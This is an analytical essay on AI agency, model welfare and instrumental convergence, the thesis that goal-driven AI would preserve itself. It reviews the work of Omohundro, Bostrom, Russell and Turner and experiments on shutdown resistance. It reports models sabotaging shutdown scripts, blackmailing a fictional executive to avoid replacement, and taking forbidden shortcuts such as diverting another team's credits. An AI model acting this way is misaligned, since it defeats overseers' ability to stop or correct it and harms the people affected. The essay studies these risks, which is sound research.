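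Robert Sternberg's earlier definition of intelligence let people choose their own goals, but his *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021) defines adaptive intelligence as the use of collective talent in the service of the common good. He blames the older idea of intelligence for helping to speed up climate change, pollution and inequality. According to an article on his approach in the education magazine *Phi Delta Kappan*, a good answer to a problem has to promote a common good over the long and short term, balance one's own interests with those of others, and draw on positive ethical values. An engineer's very profitable new process would not meet these criteria if it poisoned a river.

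Sternberg's proposal makes most sense as advice about what schools should teach and assess. As a general definition it has the same fault as Cipolla's, because the engineer's chemistry may be excellent. The Phi Delta Kappan article also makes the empirical claim that people who do well on ordinary test problems may struggle with adaptive problems, because the two kinds are so different. If so, good judgement about the common good would be a separate skill and would deserve its own test, though that test would not have to be called a test of intelligence.

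### Which part of an AI system is "itself"?

For a bee or a mathematician, it is usually clear who the agent is. An AI model has no single body, so before asking whether it benefits, we have to decide what "it" refers to, and there are at least four candidates.

| Candidate | What keeps it going | What the proof of VP ≠ VNP did for it |
|---|---|---|
| The *weights* | Someone stores the file that holds them | Nothing |
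| One *running copy*, which uses the weights on a particular task | Computing time and usually an unfinished task | Brought its work closer to an end |
| The *character*, such as the personality that people know as Claude | Developers keep training models to show it | Added to its reputation |
| The *model line*, the series of successive versions | The company goes on developing it | Probably helped, if success attracts money and customers |

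If the agent is the weights, it survives as long as they are stored, even if they never run. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models, so retirement would stop such an agent from doing anything but would not destroy it.

A running copy lasts for a much shorter time, perhaps only the length of one task. If staying in operation were a benefit, the copy would gain by working slowly, and one that found the proof quickly would be less intelligent than one that worked slowly, which is absurd. People can also start many copies at once. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its models, notes that Claude can run as several instances at once and can lack lasting memory.

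The character is harder to define. The same weights can produce different characters under different instructions, and developers can train a later model to have much the same personality as an earlier one. Anthropic wants Claude to have a positive and stable identity. Observers can recognise a stable character, but it is less clear what would be good for it. For example, people don't think Sherlock Holmes benefits from being famous.

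The answer about the theorem changes if we treat the model line as the agent, because a success that brings in money helps pay for the next version. Even Lee's definition may then count the proof as useful to the system that produced it.

Copies also blur the line between selfishness and altruism. Suppose a running copy gives up its computing time so that another copy can finish. If the agent is the running copy, this is a sacrifice. If the agent is the weights, it loses nothing, and the act may even be prudent. Experiments in which models protect other models, described in a later section, raise the same question.

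### Can an artefact have interests?

Choosing a candidate for the agent does not show that anything can be good for it. A common view in environmental ethics is that organisms have interests of their own and artefacts do not. On this view, a plant's roots grow for the sake of the plant itself, while a knife is sharp for the sake of the cook who uses it.

John Basl explains in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* that synthetic biology challenges this view because its products can be both artefacts and organisms. If engineers assembled a bacterium to clean up oil, it would feed, repair itself and divide like any other bacterium, so it would be strange to deny that sugar benefits it just because it was made in a laboratory. If being designed does not rule out having interests, anyone who denies that a computer has them needs a different reason.

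What counts as a benefit depends partly on what gives a thing its ends. On an *aetiological* account, the end of a part or activity comes from the history that explains why it is there. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts to survive. Artefacts have such histories too. A chess program contains its search routine because the routine helps it to win, and a language model has its weights because they scored well in training. So this account doesn't easily support the claim that organisms have real ends while machines have none.

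Basl distinguishes interests that depend on having a mind from what he calls *teleo interests*, which a thing has just by being organised towards an end. He thinks current machines may have teleo interests, but that we can ignore these when we decide what to do. That seems right, since otherwise we would have to consider the interests of even simple machines such as toasters.

Teleo interests do not help the benefit condition much either. If doing what it was designed to do is good for a chess program, then the program benefits whenever it wins. The condition then amounts to the aim reading and excludes hardly anything. To exclude the chess program, a defender of the condition has to require that the agent have a body that maintains itself, as the enactive writers do, or a mind that can fare well or badly.

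### The dispute over model welfare

Whether an AI system can fare badly became a matter of public dispute in 2026. In January Anthropic wrote, "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter morally. People usually judge whether other creatures can feel by how closely their bodies and behaviour resemble ours. This method is hard to apply to Claude, because its mix of similarities and differences is unlike that of any person or animal. Anthropic also said it should not let the burden of caring for models bias its judgement.

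Anthropic has acted on this uncertainty. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, added rules about abusive behaviour towards its models. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that the ban covers "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" and doesn't apply to users who occasionally swear at a chatbot. In February the company had interviewed Claude Opus 3, a model it was retiring, about its preferences and then given it a blog. These measures protect different things. The cruelty rule covers running copies, keeping a retired model's weights preserves the weights, and a blog mostly gives the character an outlet.

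Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, takes the opposite view in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He says that AI systems do not feel or suffer and have no underlying motivations. He gives three reasons for rejecting Anthropic's approach. First, Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, so Claude is only repeating its training when it expresses that uncertainty. Second, Anthropic teaches Claude to show human-like qualities, so people mistake imitation for a self. Third, consciousness probably evolved to help living bodies stay alive, and language models have no drive to survive or keep themselves stable.

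His point about training is correct, but it also applies to denials. A model trained to deny having feelings would deny them whether or not it had any, so both claims and denials are weak evidence. Anthropic's argument for caution doesn't depend on Claude's statements, because it starts from how hard it is to compare Claude with people and animals.

The biological argument is stronger, and it resembles the enactive account of needs. But Suleyman concedes that the science of consciousness is not settled, so the argument is a reason to think suffering unlikely, not to rule it out. The argument also conflates two ideas about what consciousness requires. If it requires a living body, no machine made of chips will ever be conscious, but if it only requires having something to keep stable, Di Paolo's robot with a temperature to regulate might qualify.

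Suleyman worries most that a capable system that believes it has feelings and rights may be impossible to restrain. According to TechSpot, he later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" and said that Microsoft would not do it while he was there. He objected in particular to telling Claude that it may act as a conscientious objector. Anthropic does use that phrase, but in the same document it asks Claude not to lie, sabotage or escape to prevent people from pausing or retraining it. The company admits that it is somewhat uncomfortable asking this of something whose interests might matter.

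Even if Suleyman is right about control, models might still be able to suffer. Something could both suffer and become dangerous when told that it suffers, though that would be very inconvenient. A company can also protect a model without telling it during training that it deserves protection. For example, the company can ban cruel users without mentioning the ban to the model, although later models may well read about it in their training data. Researchers could test the worry about control by training two otherwise identical models, one on text that calls its moral status uncertain and one on text that says it has none, and comparing how each responds to correction.

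Neither side doubts that these systems can be extremely capable. Suleyman denies that AI has any welfare, but in the same essay he writes of the challenge of controlling something "more capable and more intelligent than all of humanity". He is using "intelligent" to mean successful at tasks. If intelligence required welfare, he would be contradicting himself, and Anthropic could not call Claude intelligent, even though Claude wrote the proof, until it found out whether anything can be good or bad for Claude.

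## Whether a system with any goal has reason to preserve itself

A machine with no welfare may still have a practical reason to stay in operation, because it cannot finish a task once it is switched off. If every capable system had that reason, the choice between the two kinds of definition would matter less than it seems to, since a system good enough at reaching goals would also look after itself. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that systems with very different final goals tend to share instrumental goals, and staying in operation is the standard example.

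### From a chess robot to a general thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. If it is switched off, it can't play any more chess, so a plan that ends that way is very bad by its own standard. If the robot can foresee being switched off and can prevent it, it will, even if nobody built in a fear of death. By the same reasoning, the robot has reason to copy itself onto other machines and take resources that would improve its game. Ordinary chess programs do none of this because they choose only among moves on the board.

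Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and he said he didn't care what the goal was. He argued that self-protection follows from this task-success definition. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he extended the argument to companies, insect hives and bacteria. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

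The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", which does not require the planner to gain anything. He used Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday and so chooses agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Bostrom allowed that this man may be irrational but said he could still be highly intelligent. If intelligence had to benefit the agent's welfare, the man's planning for his Tuesdays would not count as intelligent, however excellent it was.

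Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. He also argued that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future has an instrumental reason to preserve itself in many situations, because it could do more for that goal later if it still existed. He claimed only that such agents would care about their survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. He disliked the word "drive", and pointed out that most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, without feeling any drive to do so.

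Bostrom thought that, for software, keeping the same goal could matter more than survival. If engineers copy a robot's program into a new body and scrap the old one, the robot can still pursue its goal. But if they replace the goal and leave the body alone, nothing is left to pursue the original goal. People tend to care more about surviving than about keeping the same goals, because survival is usually one of their final goals.

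### The coffee robot in numbers

Stuart Russell used a coffee-fetching robot as his example instead of a chess player. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he wrote that the robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, and that this incentive was a "logical consequence" of its purpose rather than built in.

Suppose the robot's only goal is to deliver the coffee, which is worth 1. There is a 0.1 chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. It can prevent this by disabling the switch first, which reduces its payoff by *c*. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *c* if it disables the switch, because it is then certain to deliver the coffee.

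| Cost of disabling the switch | Value of disabling it | Value of leaving it alone | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 | Disables the switch |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Leaves it alone |

The robot is indifferent when *c* is exactly 0.1. More generally, if the unfinished task is worth *V* and the chance of a shutdown is *p*, the robot disables the switch only when *c* is less than *p* × *V*. Russell is right that a motive for self-protection can appear even if nobody built one in. But whether the robot acts on that motive depends on *c*, which the goal alone does not determine.

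### The 2019 debate

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador rejected the worry that AI systems would develop a drive to survive or dominate. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which is close to Omohundro's definition. They argued that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve, so in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled". In their view, intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate, just as having horns does not.

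This is a good argument against expecting basic self-preservation in a machine that people designed, but it doesn't apply to derived self-preservation, which needs no instinct. Russell made that reply when LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. He described a toy problem in which a robot has to fetch coffee, a person might switch it off with some probability, "however small", and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best way to fetch the coffee is then to press the button.

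The words "however small" hold only because pressing the button in Russell's problem carries no penalty. When *c* is 0, the robot compares 1 with 0.9, or 1 with 0.999, and disabling always has the higher value. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If an attack gave people a 0.3 chance of stopping the robot before it delivered the coffee, attacking would be worth only 0.7. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, and compared this to denying that 2 + 2 is 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. This is a fair reply about the toy problem, but Zador's objection matters for real robots, which would seldom have such a button to press without a penalty.

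LeCun's main answer was that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective "without some safeguard terms". He compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. A safeguard term is a penalty inside the objective, such as minus 0.2 for touching the switch, which raises *c*.

A robot that got better at avoiding detection would face less risk of retaliation, so Zador's part of *c* would shrink. LeCun's part, a penalty written into the objective, would stay the same size, but a more capable robot might find a way to stay on that the penalty did not cover, such as locking the kitchen door so that nobody could reach the switch. The relevant value of *c* is the lowest one among all the methods the robot can find. Richard Mallah, another participant, similarly objected that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective.

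LeCun also pointed out that the robot no longer has a motive to disable the switch once it has delivered the coffee. The rest of the task is then worth 0, so doing so incurs the penalty *c* and gains nothing. A robot that was only 99.9% sure the coffee had arrived could gain at most 0.001 by staying on to check, and any penalty above 0.001 would outweigh that.

This helps much less with long tasks. Suppose the robot has a hundred cups to deliver, each worth 1, and there is a 0.1 chance that somebody will switch it off for good before it delivers the first. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 90, and disabling it is worth 100 − *c*. The earlier penalty of 0.2 no longer protects the switch, because 99.8 is more than 90. The penalty would have to be above 10. LeCun said in the same thread that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives. In this model, the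 motive to survive can never be stronger than the goal it serves, but it can be very strong if the goal is large.

LeCun and Russell also disagreed about correcting mistakes. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when it saw the side effects, and that any objective should be open to amendment. Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which was the error LeCun thought nobody would make. Facebook's software had no way to resist an amendment, so the example leaves out the hardest case, a system that plans ahead and understands what the engineers are about to do. Such a system would have the reason Bostrom described to keep its old goal, and a designer would have to penalise that kind of resistance too.

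Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought the dispute was essentially about whether people could fix misaligned objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell was not, which seems a fair summary of their attitudes to risk. LeCun also argued that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because each executed behaviour it had learned in advance, without regard to an objective. That argument is much weaker now. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes language agents that take an objective from a user, make a plan, carry it out and adjust it as results come in.

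Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people do not behave this way. Someone fetching a coffee for a friend doesn't start accumulating the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them. Mitchell thinks the single-minded optimiser in these stories resembles a large corporation more than a person.

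Hinton overstates the point by saying "any" goal, because some agents have goals that they can finish in a minute or that another system could finish for them. Mitchell's example shows that the motive is usually weak in people, but not that it is absent. People have many other goals and would face serious consequences for attacking anyone who kept them from getting coffee. Yet a person who is about to drop their wallet down a drain on the way to the café will grab it, partly because they need it to buy the coffee. Mitchell also mentioned Sora, a video generator that nobody suspects of trying to avoid shutdown. Sora does not plan actions in the world, so it is poor evidence about systems that do.

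### A robot that is unsure of its goal

Russell's own remedy, which does not depend on penalties, is to leave the robot unsure what people prefer. An attempt to switch it off then gives it information about those preferences.

Suppose the robot assigns a 0.9 chance to carrying on being worth 1 and a 0.1 chance to it doing harm worth −5, perhaps because the coffee would make the customer ill. A person who knows which is true will press the switch only if carrying on would do harm. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. If it disables the switch without penalty, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.40. The chance of a shutdown is still 0.1, as in the original example, but now the robot has reason to keep the switch working.

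The result depends on the person's judgement. If the person also pressed the switch by mistake in six out of ten harmless cases, leaving it alone would be worth only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the robot would do better to disable it. The result also depends on the robot staying uncertain. A robot that was sure the coffee was harmless would face the original problem again, because it would have a fixed goal and a person could stop it from achieving that goal. Russell thinks a machine can keep learning about human values without ever becoming completely certain of them.

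### Counting the places a system could end up

The coffee example uses a hand-picked goal, so it doesn't show whether self-protection is common among possible goals or limited to a few. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first general proof about this. The paper examines which behaviour is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards in simplified environments, each with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state.

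Suppose an agent can either enter an "off" state, where it stays forever, or go to a junction from which it can settle permanently in state A, B or C. The agent maximizes its average reward over an endless run, so rewards along the way make no difference and it chooses the end state with the highest reward. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best. The agent therefore has a one in four chance of choosing "off" and a three in four chance of going to the junction. With 99 other end states instead of three, its chance of going to the junction would be 99 in 100.

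The theorem does not need random draws. Suppose "off" has a reward of 4 and A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, so this agent shuts down. The same four rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. In 6 of them "off" still gets the 4, and in the other 18 it goes to A, B or C. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the side with more end states as favour "off".

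Their larger example is the video game Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. In the position they describe, a player who goes left is killed by a ghost and ends in a single "game over" state, while going elsewhere keeps thousands of possibilities open. For most reward functions the best player avoids the ghost, although most of those functions are nothing like Pac-Man's normal score.

The result depends heavily on how much the agent values future rewards. An agent that cared only about its next reward would compare just two states, "off" and the junction, and would be equally likely to prefer either. The proof also covers only perfect behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they add that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so nobody should treat a real one as a random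 pick. Training a system on a reward also does not guarantee that the system will adopt that reward as its goal.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the result depends on the number of end states. He replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine end states in the example above, there are twelve in all, and only three lie beyond the junction. The best one is beyond the junction only one time in four, so by the same theorem, most agents would go to Dreamland.

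Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the view that a sensible agent would value nine ways of counting sheep about as much as one, and this does seem right. Otherwise, people could pacify dangerous machines by telling them about Dreamland, which nobody believes. But an agent that reasons this way chooses by what the states are worth to it, so the number of states no longer predicts its choice. Being off and counting sheep are equally useless to the coffee robot, because neither delivers coffee. The coffee calculation therefore supports derived self-preservation better than the theorem does, although it covers only one goal at a time.

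Later work tried to account for training. As Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. The counting argument then applies again in situations unlike anything in training, where most of those reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that learning doesn't work this way. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not be unsure about stealing an albino snake just because they have never seen one. Current models generalise in a similar way, though imperfectly, so an agent that has often accepted shutdown is likely to accept it in somewhat unfamiliar conditions.

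### When death is worth zero

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence adds up rewards and does not treat the agent's death as a special case. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter worked out what this implies for AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, and for its close variants. They defined death as the point after which an agent takes no more actions and receives no more observations or rewards. An agent that maximises total reward therefore gives death a value of exactly 0, even if nothing in its program represents death.

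Suppose an agent can work, rest or die, and its rewards per turn normally lie between 0 and 1. Suppose we then subtract 1 from every reward.

| Option | Original reward per turn | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Rest | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Die | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the same number from every reward usually leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, and here the agent still prefers work to rest. But the agent receives no rewards after death, so the subtraction doesn't change the value of death, which moves from the agent's last choice to its first. Martin and colleagues proved this for an agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids actions that lead to certain death, provided that some other action leads to a positive reward. If its rewards are always negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever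 one is available.

The two agents are equally good at planning and agree about everything except whether to go on existing. This difference comes from where the designer set zero on the reward scale and reflects nothing about the task. The designer can easily remove it by treating death as a state with its own reward and shifting that reward along with the rest, which leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Legg and Hutter's measure uses rewards that are never negative, so the agents that score highest on it will tend to avoid certain death, but this is a result of how Legg and Hutter chose to write down the rewards.

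An agent that has to learn about its environment may underestimate its risk of dying. AIXI can never observe its own death, so each time it survives a danger, it becomes more confident that the danger was not real. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually takes falls towards zero, whatever the true risk. Animals avoid this problem because natural selection works on many individuals. A fox cannot learn from a fatal fall, but foxes that stayed away from cliffs left more descendants. This gives some support to agent-benefit definitions, since natural selection can produce caution that an individual could not learn from its own experience.

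Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using negative rewards for safety, so that a system would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They admitted that a suicidal machine would bring its own risks.

### Useful, pursued and pursued at any cost

Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. The first is that certain things, such as survival, would help agents reach a wide range of goals, and the second is that agents are likely to pursue those things. Arguments for catastrophic risk from AI depend on a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue those things far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

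Staying on is useful to the coffee robot whenever there is any chance of a shutdown, but the robot pursues it only if the loss from doing so is below 0.1. It would do something catastrophic to stay on only if that were the method with the smallest loss it could find and its objective gave the harm almost no weight. A proof that survival is useful for nearly every goal therefore does not settle whether a system would pursue survival or do something catastrophic to secure it.

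Thorstad doubts that capable systems would give harm so little weight. Russell imagined a machine that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives tumours to everyone alive to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that such models don't interpret instructions as literally as Russell feared, but it is weak evidence about what they would do, since a model can describe the right action and then take another.

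Tarsney responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and to similar criticism from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. He tries to defend what he calls an "element of truth" in the thesis. He gives agents arbitrary preferences over final outcomes instead of the repeated rewards that Turner and colleagues used. He proves that power is useful for most final goals in this setting, and he treats survival as a form of power because a dead agent has none. But he also proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options. If one choice leads to outcomes A or B and another to C or D, nobody can say which is better without knowing what the agent wants.

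An option that gave an agent absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it liked, would be at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent's goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about other agents. He defends one premise of the argument for catastrophe, but says he is not sure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

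*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies more directly to Gallow, who argued that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices and don't guarantee them. The paper argues that if a goal requires a system to operate for a certain period, shutting the system down sooner makes success less likely by definition, so no statistics about random goals are needed. This is correct for such goals, but it shows only that survival is useful for achieving them.

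The philosopher Elliott Thornley tried to show how the usefulness of avoiding shutdown would lead an agent to resist it. In the theorem that Thorstad sets out, an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley makes six assumptions, most of them standard requirements of consistent choice. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably try to keep it unpressed. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, except through what happens afterwards. In the coffee example, this sets the direct cost of tampering to 0.

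Thorstad replies with a story about his dog, which likes to pick up disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but would rather drop it than disobey. An AI system could have similar preferences, and a request to shut down would also warn it that something might be wrong, as in Russell's remedy. Thornley argues that training a system to be averse to tampering would be hard. Thorstad thinks a special aversion is necessary only if the system already cares very little about what people want. Experiments are needed to find out how hard the training would be, since neither the theorem nor the dog example can show this.

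Thornley has also proposed removing the motive altogether by building agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, but still do as well as they can in whatever time they get. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this idea with agents that collect coins on a small grid. In an example based on these grids, the game ends after two steps unless the agent moves onto a button, which adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins. An agent trained in the new way presses it about half the time and, whether or not it does, collects nearly as many coins as the time allows.

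Thorstad objects that this wastes ability. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 10, the ordinary agent collects 10 while the neutral one averages 5.5, and the gap has no upper limit. The loss arises only where the agent decides how long it runs, so a company could avoid much of it by leaving the agent on. But a neutral robot might also be careless about recharging its battery, which would make it a poor choice for long jobs. A neutral agent could plan extremely well within its time and still have no interest in having more, so it would count as intelligent under Bostrom's definition but not under one that requires behaviour to serve survival.

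### What basic and derived self-preservation predict

A system that resists shutdown in the middle of a task might be protecting the task or protecting itself. Omohundro and Russell predict derived self-preservation, which comes from planning. Hendrycks's argument about selection among AI systems predicts basic self-preservation, which would remain when there was nothing left to plan for. To tell them apart, an observer has to change the situation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that continued operation may be worthless once the task is complete or another system can take over, and either change would be a useful test. It adds that a system that prefers to stay on can resist only if it has some action available that affects the shutdown.

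The table covers cases where such an action is available, and it describes each motive on its own. A real system, like a person, could have both.

| Situation | Basic self-preservation | Derived self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | Still avoids shutdown | Accepts shutdown |
| The system has no task | Still protects itself | Does nothing to protect itself |
| Another system can finish the task equally well | Still avoids shutdown | Accepts shutdown |
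| A copy with the same goal will keep running | Depends on whether the system counts the copy as itself | Accepts shutdown if the copy can do the work |
| The task grows from one cup of coffee to a hundred | Resists about as much as before | Resists more |
| Resisting would cost more than it could add to the task | May resist anyway | Accepts shutdown |
| Shutting down would help the task | Hesitates or refuses | Shuts itself down |
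| People want to replace its goal but leave it running | Accepts, unless it counts the goal as part of itself | Resists, because the present goal would suffer |

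## What experiments show about self-preservation in AI systems

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, put language models in much the same position as the coffee robot. Each model had to solve a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, it received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's model o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown to finish the problems, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

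### Survival or unclear instructions?

In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) rebuilt the test at Google DeepMind. They suspected that the instructions did not make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version of the test | Episodes in which the model complied at once |
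|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure makes the model look worse than it was, because the two researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early. The last row is the most informative because a system with basic self-preservation would still avoid shutdown after finishing its task, and this one did not.

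Gemini's written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Whenever it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those episodes, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared the test to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume the warning is another puzzle.

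A reader of the post objected that this is not an alternative to instrumental convergence, because the model had a goal, shutdown would have blocked it, and the model acted accordingly. The objection is right, and the experiment is a fairly good demonstration of derived self-preservation. The two sides' real disagreement was over how reassuring the clearer instructions were. If the motive comes from the task, people can remove it by stating that shutdown takes priority. The reader replied that people would have to do this for every undesirable means to every goal, since each new run of a model could again work out that staying on is useful.

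Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models may have a mild preference for survival that obedience outweighs. In the 2026 version of their paper, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that stronger instructions reduced sabotage in most models but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would never run again raised sabotage modestly, but only in models that already engaged in it. Their title nonetheless attributes the sabotage to incomplete tasks.

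The results of another 2025 experiment are harder to explain by a model's need to finish its work. Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace the model, and the model found evidence that the executive was having an affair. Most of the models blackmailed the executive even in a version that gave them no explicit goal and described a successor with exactly the same aims. If they valued their survival only as a means to those aims, they should have let the successor take over. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted the description of the successor or reasoned that their own removal would hurt the company.

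The scenario offered only one way to avoid replacement, which was harmful. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns that this design may have prompted problem-solving rather than self-preservation. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the samples where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test.

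### Tests in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office tasks rather than dramatic scenarios. The tasks included keeping a cloud service running on a short budget and submitting an analysis before a virtual machine closed. Each had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade, such as taking credits from another team. Each model ran eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models showed what the study calls instrumental behaviour in 86 runs (5.1%).

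| Change to the task | Compared with | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The approved route no longer works | The ordinary version | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | The ordinary version | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | The ordinary version | +4.8 |
| Success is critical | The ordinary version | 0.0 |
| The agent's existence is also at stake | The critical version | −0.5 |
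| The permitted shortcut is useless | A permitted and useful shortcut | −7.6 |

Blocking the approved route raised the number of cases from 4 in 210 runs to 37. The models took the shortcut mainly when they needed it, which is how a system behaves when it picks means for their usefulness. A review of the 86 cases found that 83 served the task, and in 74 of those the model had tried the approved route first. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. When the approved route was blocked in the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

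So the models were protecting their tasks. The study is weaker evidence about whether they would protect themselves, because in several of the tasks the shortcut would not obviously have kept the agent running. For example, moving credits between teams saves a budget, so even an agent with a strong drive to survive would have little extra reason to do it when its existence is threatened.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents comply with requests to shut down. The team inserted these requests at ten different points in records of software work, and the agent could use a digital signature to check whether a request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest failure rate for a single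 model on any set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

On all three sets, agents resisted least after a message that the requesting team had cancelled the task. That fits a derived motive, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. When agents carried on, many gave no reason. Others put the task first or wrote that they had nearly finished, and Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry.

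Some of the resistance protected neither the agent nor the task. On the set with the 3.6% rate, the most common reason agents gave was that the request looked suspicious. When Anthropic's Fable 5 had no signature to check, its non-compliance on that set rose from 0% to 23%. But an agent that obeys every stop request is not safer than one that checks who sent it. When researchers planted 32 fake requests in files, Fable 5 stopped for only one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26.

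Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in the instructions, and their agents had no chance to prevent a request from arriving. Mia Hopman, Jannes Elstner and colleagues looked for hidden pursuit of goals such as self-preservation in four realistic settings. Elstner reports rates near zero, except for a 3% rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompts written to encourage agency could push the rates much higher, but prompts from real products rarely did.

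### When the decision is about the agent

The strongest evidence that something besides the task affects agents' behavior comes from *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report faults in its own dose checks and has information that the report will get it deactivated. The agent acts through simulated tools, so the researchers can compare its statements with its actions.

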